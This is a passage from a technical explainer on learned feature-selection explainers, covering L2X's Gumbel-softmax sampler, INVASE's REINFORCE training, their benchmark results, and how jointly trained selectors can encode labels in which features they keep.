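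L2X uses a single network for all sets of k features, because training a separate one for each set is not feasible. The network's input always has the original length, with zeros in place of the hidden features. For text, L2X sets a hidden word's embedding (the vector that represents the word in the network) to zero.

Chen and colleagues assume that the features are continuous. A continuous feature is almost never exactly zero, so the zeros show which features were hidden, and the network can output the distribution for the remaining set. The assumption fails for handwritten digits, where black pixels are usually zero. The predictor then gets the same input whether a black patch is kept or hidden, so the selector cannot indicate where ink is missing.

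### Getting a gradient through a random choice

The L2X selector gives the features weights w_1 to w_d that sum to 1. Training requires knowing how the score would change if the weight of a word such as "boring" rose slightly. A small rise almost always leaves the drawn set of words unchanged, but occasionally it swaps one word for another. The score therefore changes in jumps, and backpropagation, which relies on slopes, gets a slope of zero.

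Averaging the score over all possible sets would solve this, but there are far too many sets. Another approach, REINFORCE, draws sets at random and raises the probability of those that scored well. Its gradients are correct on average but very noisy. *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* (Jang, Gu and Poole, 2016) and *The Concrete Distribution* (Maddison, Mnih and Teh, 2016) independently introduced a less noisy alternative, which Chen and colleagues adapted.

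It starts from an older way to draw one feature at random. For each feature, draw a number u_i uniformly between 0 and 1 and compute

G_i = −log(−log u_i)

Then take the feature with the largest log w_i + G_i. This noise, called Gumbel noise, has the convenient property that feature i comes out largest with probability exactly w_i. All the randomness now sits in G, which does not depend on the selector. The only step left without a useful slope is taking the largest, and a softmax replaces it:

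C_i = exp((log w_i + G_i)/τ) / Σ_j exp((log w_j + G_j)/τ)

The result is a vector of positive numbers that sum to 1. At any temperature τ, its largest entry is at feature i with probability w_i. As τ approaches zero, that entry approaches 1 and the others approach 0. Lowering the temperature brings the vector closer to a discrete choice but makes the gradients noisier. Maddison and colleagues note that the gradients are biased for the original problem at any temperature, because they are computed for the softened version. Jang and colleagues start with a high temperature and lower it during training, while Chen and colleagues keep it at 0.1.

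### From one feature to k

To select k features, L2X draws k such vectors independently, all with the same weights, and takes the largest value that each feature receives in any of them:

V_i = max( C_i¹, …, C_iᵏ )

V serves as the mask. The table works through one case with four features, k = 2 and τ = 0.1.

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight w | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
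| log w | −2.30 | −1.61 | −1.20 | −0.92 |
| First draw, noise G | 0.37 | −0.19 | 1.50 | 0.67 |
| First draw, log w + G | −1.94 | −1.80 | 0.30 | −0.24 |
| First draw, C¹ | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.996 | 0.004 |
| Second draw, noise G | −0.48 | 0.67 | 0.09 | 1.03 |
| Second draw, log w + G | −2.78 | −0.94 | −1.12 | 0.11 |
| Second draw, C² | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| Mask V | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.996 | 1.000 |

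The mask keeps features 3 and 4 almost unchanged and removes the other two. At a temperature of 1, the first draw would have given the four features weights of 0.06, 0.07, 0.55 and 0.32, and the predictor would have received a scaled-down copy of every feature.

Both draws can select the same feature. If feature 3 had received noise of 2.25 in the second draw instead of 0.09, it would have been selected again, and the mask would have been 0.000, 0.000, 1.000 and 0.004. The predictor would have received a single feature even though k is 2. With these weights, both draws select the same feature in 0.1² + 0.2² + 0.3² + 0.4² = 30% of cases.

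The shortfall grows with k. Suppose a selector has found ten useful words in a review and gives each a weight of 0.1. Ten independent draws then select about 6.5 different words on average, and they select all ten in fewer than 1 in 2,000 cases. So the predictor almost never trains on the ten-word set that the user will see.

With the mask in place, the training objective is

maximize E[ Σ_y p(y | x) · log q(y | V ⊙ x) ]

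where ⊙ multiplies the mask and the input entry by entry, and the expectation covers both the inputs and the Gumbel noise. Each training step takes a batch of inputs with the model's class probabilities, draws fresh noise, computes the masks, and adjusts the selector and the predictor along the gradient of this one quantity.

To explain a new input, the selector computes the weights in one pass, and the k features with the largest weights form the explanation. Unlike training, this step uses no noise, temperature, or predictor.

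### The experiments of 2018

Chen and colleagues first tested L2X on synthetic data, where the relevant features are known. Each input has ten features, which are independent standard normal variables in the first three datasets. In the fourth, X1 is centered on 3 or −3 with equal probability and determines which other features the label depends on.

| Dataset | Log-odds of label 1 | Relevant features |
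|---|---|---|
| XOR | X1·X2 | 1 and 2 |
| Orange skin | X1² + X2² + X3² + X4² − 4 | 1 to 4 |
| Nonlinear additive | −100·sin(2·X1) + 2·abs(X2) + X3 + e^(−X4) | 1 to 4 |
| Switch | the orange skin formula on features 2 to 5, or the additive formula on features 6 to 9 | 1 and four others |

For each dataset they trained a neural network, set k to the number of relevant features, and explained the network's predictions with L2X and five other methods. These included LIME, Kernel SHAP, and DeepLIFT, which takes the difference between the network's outputs for an input and a reference input and traces it back through the network. Each method ranked the ten features of each example, and they scored it by the median rank of the relevant features over 10,000 examples. L2X did best on the additive and switch data and tied with DeepLIFT and SHAP on XOR. On orange skin, every method was close to perfect.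 L2X was also faster than LIME and SHAP on these examples, even including its training time.

However, the median can hide a badly ranked feature. With four relevant features, the best possible median rank is 2.5, but the ranks 1, 2, 3 and 10 also have a median of 2.5. On the switch data, a method could rank X1, the feature that controls the others, last in every example and still get the best possible score of 3. A good score there therefore does not show that L2X found X1.

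The additive dataset has a different problem, which is that X1 determines most labels almost alone. According to the formula, the sine term exceeds 10 in absolute value for about 94% of inputs, while the other three terms add up to about 3 on average. It therefore isn't obvious that a good explanation should include the other three features at all.

For real data, Chen and colleagues introduced post-hoc accuracy, which measures how often the original model outputs the same label for the selected features alone as for the whole input. All other features are set to zero. Because the original model is fixed, it can't learn to infer the label from which features the selector chooses, but the masked inputs are out-of-distribution for it.

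| Task | Model explained | Selection | Post-hoc accuracy | Agreement of human readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB reviews | convolutional network | 10 words | about 0.91 | 0.844 |
| IMDB reviews | hierarchical LSTM | 1 sentence | 0.849 | 0.774 |
| MNIST digits, 3 or 8 | convolutional network | 4 of 49 patches | 0.958 | not measured |

The hierarchical LSTM reads a review word by word and then sentence by sentence. Like the convolutional network, it classifies about 90% of the test reviews correctly. The paper gives its post-hoc accuracy as 0.849 in the table but 84.4% in the text.

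The last column comes from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks. They saw only the selected words or sentence from each of 500 reviews and judged whether the reviewer liked the film. Chen and colleagues compared the averaged judgments with the model's labels. For ten words, agreement was slightly higher than the 83.3% they cite for people reading whole reviews, but with 500 reviews a gap of one percentage point is within chance. They put reviews whose average judgment was neutral in neither class. If they dropped those reviews, the figure covers only selections that conveyed some sentiment. The agreement shows that the selected words are informative to a person, but the model may still have relied on other words.

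The paper also gives no figures for other methods on the reviews or digits, or for ten words picked at random, so it is hard to tell how much of the 0.91 is due to good selection.

In the digit experiment, each patch measures 4 by 4 pixels, so the four selected patches cover about 8% of the image. L2X often chose patches where a 3 and an 8 differ. The original network was right on 99.7% of whole images, and it usually gave the same answer when it saw only the selected patches. Jethani and colleagues later found that a jointly trained selector on MNIST could choose a single pixel and still allow the digit to be predicted, which is far harder to explain by the content of the selected pixels.

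### What repeated draws cost

Later work replaced the independent draws and kept the rest of L2X, which helps separate the sampler's effect from the objective's. Xie and Ermon (2019), in *Reparameterizable Subset Sampling via Continuous Relaxations*, add Gumbel noise to the log weights once and take the k largest results, which always gives k different features. To get gradients, they apply a softmax k times and reduce the scores of the features already picked after each round. In the four-feature example, this kind of sampling produces the set {3, 4} 37% of the time, compared with 24% for two independent draws.

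On IMDB the gain was small: with the same networks, post-hoc accuracy rose from 90.7% to 91.7% when ten words were selected. It rose from 82.9% to 83.2% when one sentence was selected, but a single draw cannot produce duplicates, so that difference probably comes from noise or details of the softening.

One of their examples is the six-word review "read the book forget the movie". L2X could have selected every word, since k was 10, but it left some out, and the sentiment model's confidence fell from 0.93 to 0.52. Xie and Ermon blame the repeated draws. At explanation time, though, both methods take the positions with the largest weights, so a repeated draw cannot remove a word directly. More likely, the selector had learned to give some of the blank positions after the review larger weights than the words it left out. Post-hoc accuracy would not reflect the drop in confidence, because the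 predicted label is the same at 0.52.

The disadvantage was much larger on another task. *SIMPLE* (Ahmed, Zeng and colleagues, 2022) compared samplers on beer reviews that included the reviewers' numerical ratings for aroma, taste, palate and appearance. The selector picks k words, and the predictor estimates one of the ratings from them. Annotators marked the passages about each aspect in the test reviews, and precision is the share of selected words that fall inside the right passages. SIMPLE draws exactly k words and passes the predictor a mask containing only zeros and ones. For the gradient, it uses a short recursion to compute the exact probability that each word ends up in a set of size k. The results for aroma are below, with squared errors multiplied by 100.

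| Sampler | Error, k = 5 | Error, k = 10 | Error, k = 15 | Precision, k = 5 | Precision, k = 10 | Precision, k = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2X | 5.75 | 6.68 | 7.71 | 34% | 27% | 23% |
| Xie and Ermon | 2.57 | 2.67 | 2.52 | 54% | 44% | 38% |
| SIMPLE | 2.27 | 2.23 | 3.20 | 57% | 47% | 53% |

L2X's error was more than twice the others', and it rose with k even though additional words can only add information. Xie and Ermon's sampler removes most of the gap, so the objective is not the main cause. L2X also had much larger errors on the other three ratings. Its precision was lower on appearance and taste, but on palate it had the highest average, 50% against 45% for SIMPLE, with a very wide spread between runs. *Gradient Estimation with Stochastic Softmax Tricks* (2020) also improved on L2X's relaxation for beer reviews, using a more general family of softened choices. Today, L2X is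 probably best used with its original objective and a different sampler.

### One size for every input

A better sampler returns k features more reliably, but k is still the same for a six-word review and a page-long one. Chen and colleagues leave the number to the user or suggest tuning it like any other setting. The objective gives little help with that choice because, by the standard definition, adding a feature never lowers the mutual information, so the best possible score cannot fall as k grows.

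A reader also can't tell from the finished explanation how many of its features were needed. Suppose the word "boring" has a weight of 0.97 in a review. During training, all ten draws land on it about three times in four, so the predictor usually receives only that word. The explanation still lists ten words, and the other nine are those with the next largest weights, all of them very small.

In *Explainability as statistical inference*, Senetaire, Garreau and colleagues (2023) tested selectors on synthetic data, including two datasets where no fixed k is right for every example. In these datasets, the sign of one feature decides whether the label depends on three features or five, and each case makes up half the data. With k = 3, a perfect selector misses two of the five relevant features in half the examples. With k = 5, it has to add two irrelevant features in the other half. With k =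 4, it selects one feature too few or one too many in every example.

Large values of k also require a lot of memory. *Unsupervised Dynamic Feature Selection for Robust Latent Spaces in Vision Tasks* (2025) points out that L2X's memory use grows with the number of features it may select, because every draw produces a value for every feature. Ten draws over a 400-word review produce only 4,000 values, but selecting 5,000 pixels from a 224 by 224 image would produce about 250 million, which would take up a gigabyte of memory for each image in the batch.

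A fixed k makes comparisons fair because every method selects the same number of features, and Senetaire and colleagues fixed the share of selected features in their main experiments for that reason. The alternative is a sparsity penalty, but they warn that a good value for its weight, λ, is hard to find in practice. Yoon and colleagues saw the fixed size as a key limitation of earlier methods and chose the penalty for INVASE.

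## INVASE: choosing a variable number of features by trial and reward

INVASE (instance-wise variable selection) replaces L2X's fixed k with a sparsity penalty. Yoon (2020), in *End-to-End Machine Learning Frameworks for Medicine*, a thesis with a full chapter on the method, states the goal as minimizing

E_x [ KL( p(y | x) ‖ p(y | x_S) ) + λ·|S| ]

where S is the set chosen for x and |S| is its size. L2X minimizes the same KL term, up to a constant, but only over sets of exactly k features.

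Covert and colleagues describe INVASE's version in terms of game theory, where the best set of features is the one whose joint value exceeds its total penalty by the most. In the dataset whose label depends on x1·x2, neither feature alone has enough value to offset its penalty of λ, but the two together can offset their combined penalty of 2λ.

Selecting the pair doesn't always help that much, though. If x1·x2 is close to zero, the label is nearly random even given both features, and the best choice is to select neither. At λ = 0.1, the value that Ellinson and colleagues report for the original synthetic experiments, selecting the pair lowers the loss only when one label has a probability above about 0.8, which is true for roughly one input in eight. INVASE nevertheless selected both features for practically every input in those experiments. Either the code penalized each feature less than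 the formula does, as in Hide&Seek, whose loss divides λ by the number of features, or training stopped short of the optimum.

### Three networks

Write π_i for the selector's probability of keeping feature i. INVASE flips an independent coin for each feature, so the probability of a whole mask s is

π(s | x) = Π_i π_i^(s_i) · (1 − π_i)^(1 − s_i)

The mask contains only zeros and ones from the start of training, unlike the softened masks of L2X, and it can contain any number of ones.

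The predictor receives the masked input, with zeros in the gaps, and also the mask itself. The mask lets it distinguish a hidden pixel from a black one, which L2X's predictor cannot do. It also gives the predictor direct access to the selector's choices. The predictor's loss is the cross-entropy

ℓ_pred = −log q(y | m(x, s), s)

The baseline is a third network, which sees every feature and predicts the same label. Its loss is ℓ_base = −log b(y | x), where b is the baseline's output. The selector then minimizes the average over masks of

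C(s) = ℓ_pred − ℓ_base + λ · (number of ones in s)

The difference between the two losses estimates the KL divergence in the goal, with b in place of p(y | x) and q in place of p(y | x_S). This arrangement is called actor-critic in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards for its actions. The selector is the actor, the mask is its action, and the predictor is the critic that evaluates the mask.

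One training step goes as follows:

1. Take a batch of examples and compute the selector's probabilities for each.
2. Flip the coins to get one mask per example.
3. Compute ℓ_pred and ℓ_base, and from them C(s).
4. Update the selector.
5. Update the predictor on the same masked inputs.
6. Update the baseline on the full inputs.

The thesis's pseudo-code has the wrong sign in steps 5 and 6, so implementing it as printed would make both networks worse. The loss formulas are correct. After training, only the selector is needed, and the explanation consists of the features to which it assigns a probability above 0.5.

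### A gradient from the cost alone

Coin flips block backpropagation just as L2X's random draws do. L2X softens the draws, while INVASE uses REINFORCE. For one example, the average cost is the sum of π(s | x)·C(s) over all masks. Changing the selector's weights changes the probabilities of the masks but not their costs, so

∇ Σ_s π(s | x)·C(s) = Σ_s C(s)·∇π(s | x) = Σ_s π(s | x)·C(s)·∇log π(s | x)

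The second step uses the identity ∇log π = ∇π/π, where ∇log π is known as the score function. The result is an average over masks drawn by the selector, so a single draw gives an unbiased estimate. The formula uses the value of C but not its gradient, so INVASE can penalize the number of selected features directly.

For independent coin flips the score function is very simple. If a_i is the selector's raw output for feature i, so that π_i = σ(a_i), the derivative of log π with respect to a_i is s_i − π_i. With a learning rate η, the update is

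a_i ← a_i − η · C(s) · (s_i − π_i)

Suppose an untrained selector reads a negative review containing "boring", "unrealistic" and "film", and keeps each word with probability 0.5. As in the Shapley example, the predictor gives "negative" a probability of 0.50 with neither informative word, 0.80 with "boring", 0.70 with "unrealistic" and 0.90 with both, and "film" makes no difference. Let λ be 0.05. The coins keep "boring" and "film". The predictor's loss is −log 0.80 = 0.223 and the baseline's is −log 0.90 = 0.105, so

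C = 0.223 − 0.105 + 2 × 0.05 = 0.218

| Word | Mask | s − π | C·(s − π) | New probability at η = 1 | C·(s − π) averaged over all 8 masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| boring | 1 | 0.5 | 0.109 | 0.473 | −0.078 |
| unrealistic | 0 | −0.5 | −0.109 | 0.527 | −0.044 |
| film | 1 | 0.5 | 0.109 | 0.473 | 0.013 |

This update makes "boring" less likely, although it is the most informative word. The baseline uses every word, so in this example every mask has a positive cost and becomes less likely after the selector draws it, but masks with a lower cost are reduced less. The average cost is 0.159 for masks with "boring" and 0.470 for masks without it, so the word's probability rises over many draws. The last column shows the average direction, where a negative entry raises the probability. The direction is right for all three words.

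### Why the estimates are noisy and what the baseline does

INVASE grades every feature in the mask with the same number, so "film" gets a low cost when "boring" is also in the mask and a high cost when it isn't. The only effect "film" itself has on the cost is the penalty of 0.05. This gives an average gradient of 0.0125, but the gradients from single draws have a standard deviation of 0.18. It takes about 215 draws, or about 340 without the baseline, before the noise in their average is as small as the average gradient itself.

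L2X has less of this problem because its gradient passes through the predictor and gives each word its own slope. According to *Gradient Estimation and Variance Reduction in Stochastic and Deterministic Models* (2024), it is well known that score-function gradients tend to have much higher variance than gradients of this kind.

Suppose the objective is 0.7 for every mask. The correct gradient is zero, since no mask is better than another, but without a baseline each draw would still push each a_i up or down by 0.35 at η = 1. Subtracting a baseline of 0.7 makes every estimate exactly zero. INVASE subtracts a separate baseline for each example, which matters most when a label is surprising. If a review containing "boring" and "unrealistic" is labeled "positive", a predictor given both words has a loss of 2.30, and so does the baseline. Subtracting the baseline then removes about 64% of the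 variance of the gradient for "film", compared with 36% when the label is "negative".

The subtraction doesn't change the average gradient. The probabilities of all masks sum to 1 whatever the selector's weights are, so

Σ_s π(s | x)·∇log π(s | x) = ∇ Σ_s π(s | x) = ∇1 = 0

The score function multiplied by any number that does not depend on the mask therefore averages to zero, which *Variance Reduction for Score Functions Using Optimal Baselines* (2022) calls the most fundamental property of baselines. The optimum also stays the same because, as Jethani and colleagues point out, neither the selector nor the predictor can affect the baseline term, so it does not alter the objective for either.

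INVASE's baseline is not the best one possible. *Collective is different* (2025), a paper about pattern formation that uses the same trick, derives the constant c that minimizes the variance:

c = E[ C·‖∇log π‖² ] / E[ ‖∇log π‖² ]

where C is the cost before any subtraction. In the three-word example, ‖∇log π‖² is the same for every mask, so the best constant is the average cost, 0.42. Subtracting it would reduce the 215 draws to about 56. INVASE subtracts only 0.105, the loss with all words visible. The variance is a quadratic function of c, so a baseline more than twice the best constant makes matters worse, and *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (2019) warns that a simple baseline does not guarantee lower variance. A baseline network that memorizes its training labels has the opposite problem. Its loss is close to zero, so it subtracts almost nothing.

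### Six synthetic datasets

Yoon and colleagues tested INVASE on six datasets adapted from the L2X datasets. Each has 10,000 training and 10,000 test examples with eleven independent standard normal features. The label is 1 with probability 1/(1 + e^U).

| Dataset | U | Relevant features |
|---|---|---|
| Syn1 | X1·X2 | 1, 2 |
| Syn2 | X3² + X4² + X5² + X6² − 4 | 3 to 6 |
| Syn3 | −10·sin(0.2·X7) + abs(X8) + X9 + e^(−X10) − 2.4 | 7 to 10 |
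| Syn4 | Syn1 if X11 < 0, otherwise Syn2 | 11, with 1 and 2 or with 3 to 6 |
| Syn5 | Syn1 if X11 < 0, otherwise Syn3 | 11, with 1 and 2 or with 7 to 10 |
| Syn6 | Syn2 if X11 < 0, otherwise Syn3 | 11, with 3 to 6 or with 7 to 10 |

The table gives Syn3 as Ellinson and colleagues found it in the published code. The printed formula has −10·sin(2·X7) and 2·abs(X8), and lacks the −2.4. In the code, −10·sin(0.2·X7) is close to −2·X7, so the four features have fairly similar influence. The printed sine term would often outweigh the other terms. In the last three datasets, X11 is a control-flow feature, meaning that its value determines which other features the label depends on.

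Two rates measure how accurately a method selects features. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of relevant features that the method selects. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the share of selected features that are irrelevant. If features 1, 2 and 11 are relevant and a method selects 1, 2, 3 and 4, its TPR is 2/3 and its FDR is 2/4. Both rates are averages over the test examples. When a method selects exactly as many features as are relevant, it selects one irrelevant feature for each relevant one it misses, so the two rates add up to 100%.

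The other methods needed a value of k, which Yoon set to 4 for most datasets and 5 for Syn6. The text also gives 4 for Syn1, but the TPR and FDR for that dataset add up to 100%, which implies k = 2. The entries below are TPR / FDR in percent.

| | Syn1 | Syn2 | Syn3 | Syn4 | Syn5 | Syn6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INVASE | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 92 / 0 | 100 / 10 | 85 / 1 | 90 / 7 |
| L2X | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 69 / 31 | 80 / 22 | 75 / 26 | 83 / 17 |
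| LIME | 14 / 86 | 100 / 0 | 98 / 2 | 41 / 49 | 41 / 51 | 51 / 50 |
| SHAP | 60 / 40 | 93 / 7 | 91 / 9 | 65 / 32 | 63 / 34 | 71 / 29 |

INVASE has an advantage on data where the relevant features change from one example to the next. It beat every other method on the three datasets of this kind, Syn4 to Syn6. Yoon concludes that it also did so on Syn1 to Syn3, but an ensemble of decision trees that picks one set of features for the whole dataset had a perfect score on those, and LIME found more of the relevant features in Syn3 than INVASE did.

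Splitting Syn4 by the sign of X11 shows how much INVASE gains from choosing the number of features for each sample. It selected almost exactly the relevant features when there were five, but when there were only three, it usually added about one more, for an FDR of 25%. L2X with k = 5 had an FDR of 46% on the samples with three relevant features, and 40 points of that were unavoidable because it had to select five. In Syn5, INVASE found only 69% of the relevant features when X11 was negative because it almost never selected X11, an omission that the joint objective encourages.

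Two later groups reran both methods on the switching datasets. Jethani and colleagues chose λ and k by accuracy. Ellinson and colleagues used the original λ of 0.1, set k to 5 and took the median of 20 runs.

| | Syn4 | Syn5 | Syn6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| INVASE, Yoon | 100 / 10 | 85 / 1 | 90 / 7 |
| INVASE, Jethani and colleagues | 81 / 1 | 80 / 3 | 86 / 1 |
| INVASE, Ellinson and colleagues | 90 / 4 | 83 / 1 | 90 / 9 |
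| L2X, Yoon | 80 / 22 | 75 / 26 | 83 / 17 |
| L2X, Jethani and colleagues | 79 / 22 | 81 / 20 | 81 / 19 |
| L2X, Ellinson and colleagues | 44 / 65 | 53 / 57 | 53 / 47 |

INVASE has a low false discovery rate in all three. Its lead in true positives is less certain, since the 2021 runs show only a small lead on two datasets and none on Syn5. L2X also gained far more from extra data. In a single run by Ellinson and colleagues with a million training examples, L2X's TPR rose to 83%, 90% and 91%, compared with 90%, 84% and 90% for INVASE, though L2X's FDR stayed higher on all three datasets.

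### More features and a harder choice of λ

Yoon then added 89 noise features, for 100 in total. On Syn1, INVASE still found both relevant features every time, while L2X's TPR fell to 6% and SHAP's to 4%. The switching datasets were harder for INVASE. On Syn4, its TPR was 66% and its FDR 41%, compared with 49% and 46% for L2X.

The perfect result on Syn1 depends heavily on λ. When Ellinson and colleagues repeated the 100-feature test, INVASE had an F1 score of 100 on Syn1 with λ = 0.6. (F1 is the harmonic mean of TPR and 100% minus FDR, so 100 is perfect.) But tuning on predictive performance, as is usual, gave λ = 1.2, which had an F1 score of 0. With 11 features, the λ values that gave the best predictions also did not give the best selections. In real data, nobody knows which features are relevant, so λ can only be tuned on predictions. Jethani and colleagues found another problem with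 large inputs. On MNIST images, which have 784 pixels, INVASE selected much the same pixels regardless of the digit.

Yoon also trained a new network on the selected features and measured its predictions by AUROC, the probability that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one (0.5 is chance). On Syn4 with 100 features, the network's AUROC was 0.558 with all the features, 0.678 with L2X's selections and 0.787 with INVASE's. A network given only the seven features that matter for at least some Syn4 examples had an AUROC of 0.774.

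Yoon takes the last comparison as evidence that choosing features per example improves on even the right global set. But it is odd that a network given selections missing a third of the relevant features beats one given all of them. Smaller inputs may reduce overfitting, but the new network can also learn from which features INVASE left out, and INVASE made its selections after seeing all 100 features.

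### Predicting deaths in two medical datasets

The medical data come from 40,409 patients with heart failure (MAGGIC, 31 features, death from any cause) and 38,001 participants in American and European cancer screening trials (PLCO, 106 features, death from prostate cancer). The truly relevant features are not known for these data, so Yoon again trained a network on each method's selections and reported AUROC.

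| Selection | MAGGIC, 3 years | MAGGIC, 5 years | PLCO, 5 years | PLCO, 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All features | 0.720 | 0.730 | 0.629 | 0.657 |
| INVASE | 0.722 | 0.740 | 0.637 | 0.673 |
| L2X | 0.609 | 0.607 | 0.558 | 0.583 |
| LIME | 0.637 | 0.634 | 0.597 | 0.601 |
| SHAP | 0.641 | 0.617 | 0.614 | 0.615 |

The gains over using all features are small, and the gain of 0.002 for three-year mortality is well within the reported spread of about 0.005. Keeping accuracy with fewer features is still useful, and the other three methods lost a good deal of accuracy.

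In the MAGGIC data, INVASE kept a feature with an average probability of 42.5%, or about 13 of the 31 features. The average was 53%, or about 16 features, for patients with diabetes and 39% for the others. Sixteen features is a lot for a doctor to take in as the reason for one prediction. The selections also differed between individual patients, as they should if different features matter for different patients, but Yoon did not test whether the selected features were the right ones for each patient.

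### The cost of training

Ellinson and colleagues timed the methods on the 11-feature datasets, using the same two-GPU machine. Training on 10,000 examples and explaining 10,000 more typically took 1 hour, 18 minutes and 52 seconds with INVASE and 3 seconds with L2X. They attribute INVASE's time to REINFORCE.

A shorter training run might give most of INVASE's benefit. INVASE trained for 10,000 epochs in those runs, while Jethani and colleagues trained it for 1,000 and got TPRs only 3 to 9 points lower, though with a different λ. As timed, INVASE took longer than LIME, which has no explainer to train and needed 10 minutes and 54 seconds for the same 10,000 explanations, or about 0.065 seconds each. At that rate, INVASE would have to explain about 72,000 examples before it saved time.

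## How the choice of features can carry the answer

In INVASE and L2X, the selector reads the whole input, so it can infer the label and encode it in the choice of which features to keep, which is a more serious problem than slow training. Suppose the selector detects a handwritten 7 and keeps one particular pixel, which it never keeps for any other digit. The predictor trains on these selections, so it learns to predict "7" whenever that pixel is kept. The two networks then classify digits accurately, but the explanation for every 7 is a single pixel that may have nothing to do with the digit's shape.

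Jethani and colleagues call it "encoding" when the choice of features reveals more about the label than the values of those features do. They prove that the joint objective rewards encoding, and they find it in trained selectors.

### Enough masks for every label

Their Lemma 1 applies when the input fully determines the label. If there are at least as many features as classes, and the penalty rises with every feature kept, the selector keeps at most one feature per input when it and the predictor maximize the joint objective.

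The proof relies on counting masks. With d features, the number of masks that keep at most n of them is C(d, 0) + C(d, 1) + … + C(d, n). An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so there are 785 masks with at most one pixel and 307,721 with at most two. Only ten are needed to give each digit its own mask. The predictor can then identify the digit from the mask with certainty, which gives a log-likelihood of zero, the highest possible value.

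Keeping more than one feature can only lower the score. If a selector keeps two or more features for some inputs, we can raise its score by assigning each class its own feature. Wherever the selector kept anything, it now keeps only the feature assigned to the input's class, and empty selections stay empty. The predictor can then identify the class with certainty whenever a feature is kept, and the penalty covers at most one feature per input. The penalty falls for inputs that previously kept two or more features, so the total score rises.

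An empty mask can also signal a class without keeping any pixels. The code that keeps the fewest pixels on average assigns the empty mask to the most common class, which is the digit 1 on MNIST, and keeps about 0.89 pixels per image.

Lemma 3 extends the idea to uncertain labels, where the predictor has to output a probability. It assumes that the predictor can output only a finite number of probability distributions. If there are at least as many masks with up to J features as there are distributions, then some selector and predictor can produce any chosen distribution for each input while keeping at most J features on average. For a label with two classes, the 785 smallest masks of an MNIST image are enough to encode a probability to within 0.07 percentage points, without the predictor using any pixel's value.

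Neither lemma shows that training will find such a code. On Syn1, INVASE kept both relevant features for almost every input, although a code would have scored better. With 11 features, 12 masks keep at most one feature, so a code could use them to represent the label's probability as one of 12 values. By a rough calculation, this rounding would lower the log-likelihood by about 0.002. Keeping at least one fewer feature would reduce the penalty by at least 0.009, even if the program divides λ by the number of features.

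### The condition missing from L2X's derivation

The leak arises in L2X's derivation when Chen and colleagues replace the unknown p(y | x_S) with a predictor network. Their lower bound on the mutual information holds only if the predictor's training labels follow p(y | x_S).

They don't, because the selector read the whole input before choosing S. The predictor sees the values x_S only in those cases where the selector chose S, and these need not be typical of all inputs with those values. By Bayes' rule,

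p(y | x_S, S chosen) = p(y | x_S) · p(S chosen | x_S, y) / p(S chosen | x_S)

The predictor learns the left-hand side, but the argument holds only if it learns p(y | x_S). The two are equal when the choice of S gives no further information about the label once x_S is known, as when coin flips determine S.

Suppose again that a selector keeps only "film" from positive reviews and only "this" from negative ones, that every review contains both words, and that half the reviews are positive. The selector keeps "film" in all positive reviews but in only half of all reviews, so the ratio of these rates is 1/0.5 = 2. Multiplying by this ratio raises the probability of "positive" from 0.5 to 1. The log-likelihood rises from −0.69 to 0, so the supposed lower bound is 0.69 higher than the quantity it was meant to bound.

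The bound would hold if the choice of S counted as part of what the predictor observes. The mutual information between the selection and the label would then be 0.69 in this example. But Theorem 1 of the L2X paper would no longer identify informative words, since a suitable code can make any word fully informative. Covert and colleagues therefore say that L2X's information-theoretic interpretation holds only if the second network equals p(y | x_S), which joint training does not ensure.

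Bai, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *Why Attentions May Not Be Interpretable?*, describe the same gap by comparing a mask to a medical treatment. Random assignment would reveal the effect of each treatment, but a selector assigns masks based on the input. In their analogy, a survey finds that uranium miners live as long as other people. Mining could still be harmful, because mines tend to employ people who were already stronger.

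Explanations other than masks can also carry the answer. Jethani and colleagues point out that one could train a network to output, for each input, the coefficients of a linear model that predicts the label. The network could classify the input first and then choose coefficients that produce the right answer. The coefficients would look like an explanation, but they would not show which features mattered.

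### One pixel and 96% accuracy

Jethani and colleagues tested whether trained selectors encode by running L2X, INVASE and two methods of their own, REAL-X and BASE-X, on MNIST, with 60,000 training and 10,000 test images. REAL-X trains its predictor on random masks. BASE-X is a control that uses the same penalty and gradient estimator as REAL-X but trains its predictor jointly with the selector, so a difference between the two is less likely to come from the optimizer.

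Every selector had three hidden layers and every predictor had two, with 200 units per layer. Jethani and colleagues tried six values of k or λ for each method and chose the one that gave the sparsest selections within their 5% accuracy limit. They then gave the same selections to EVAL-X, a predictor trained on random masks, separately from all the selectors.

| Method | Setting | Accuracy, own predictor | Accuracy, random-mask predictor | AUROC, random-mask predictor |
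|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2X | k = 1 | 96.0% | 11.4% | 0.561 |
| INVASE | λ = 10 | 93.1% | 50.3% | 0.883 |
| BASE-X | λ = 10 | 92.8% | 56.9% | 0.899 |
| REAL-X | λ = 5 | 93.8% | 86.7% | 0.989 |
| Whole image | none | 97.8% | not applicable | not applicable |

L2X is the clearest case. The digit 1 makes up 1,135 of the 10,000 test images, so a predictor that always answered "1" would be 11.35% accurate. EVAL-X was no more accurate than that when given the pixels L2X selected. L2X's own predictor was 96% accurate on the same pixels, so nearly all of its accuracy came from which pixel the selector had chosen.

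The 11.4% may understate what one pixel can reveal, because EVAL-X was trained with about 392 pixels visible, give or take 14, and an image with one visible pixel is far outside that range. Even so, it is hard to imagine one pixel's value supporting accuracy anywhere near 96%. Also, with k = 1, L2X can succeed only by encoding the answer in its choice of pixel, so the experiment doesn't show how much it would encode with 50 or 100 pixels. Still, anyone who tuned k for the shortest explanation that preserves accuracy would also have chosen k = 1.

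The INVASE result is harder to interpret because its selector kept much the same pixels for every digit, and a mask that never changes cannot carry information about the digit. Small differences between masks may explain part of the fall from 93.1% to 50.3%. Part may also arise because INVASE's predictor specialized in those pixels, while EVAL-X had to learn to predict from every possible subset.

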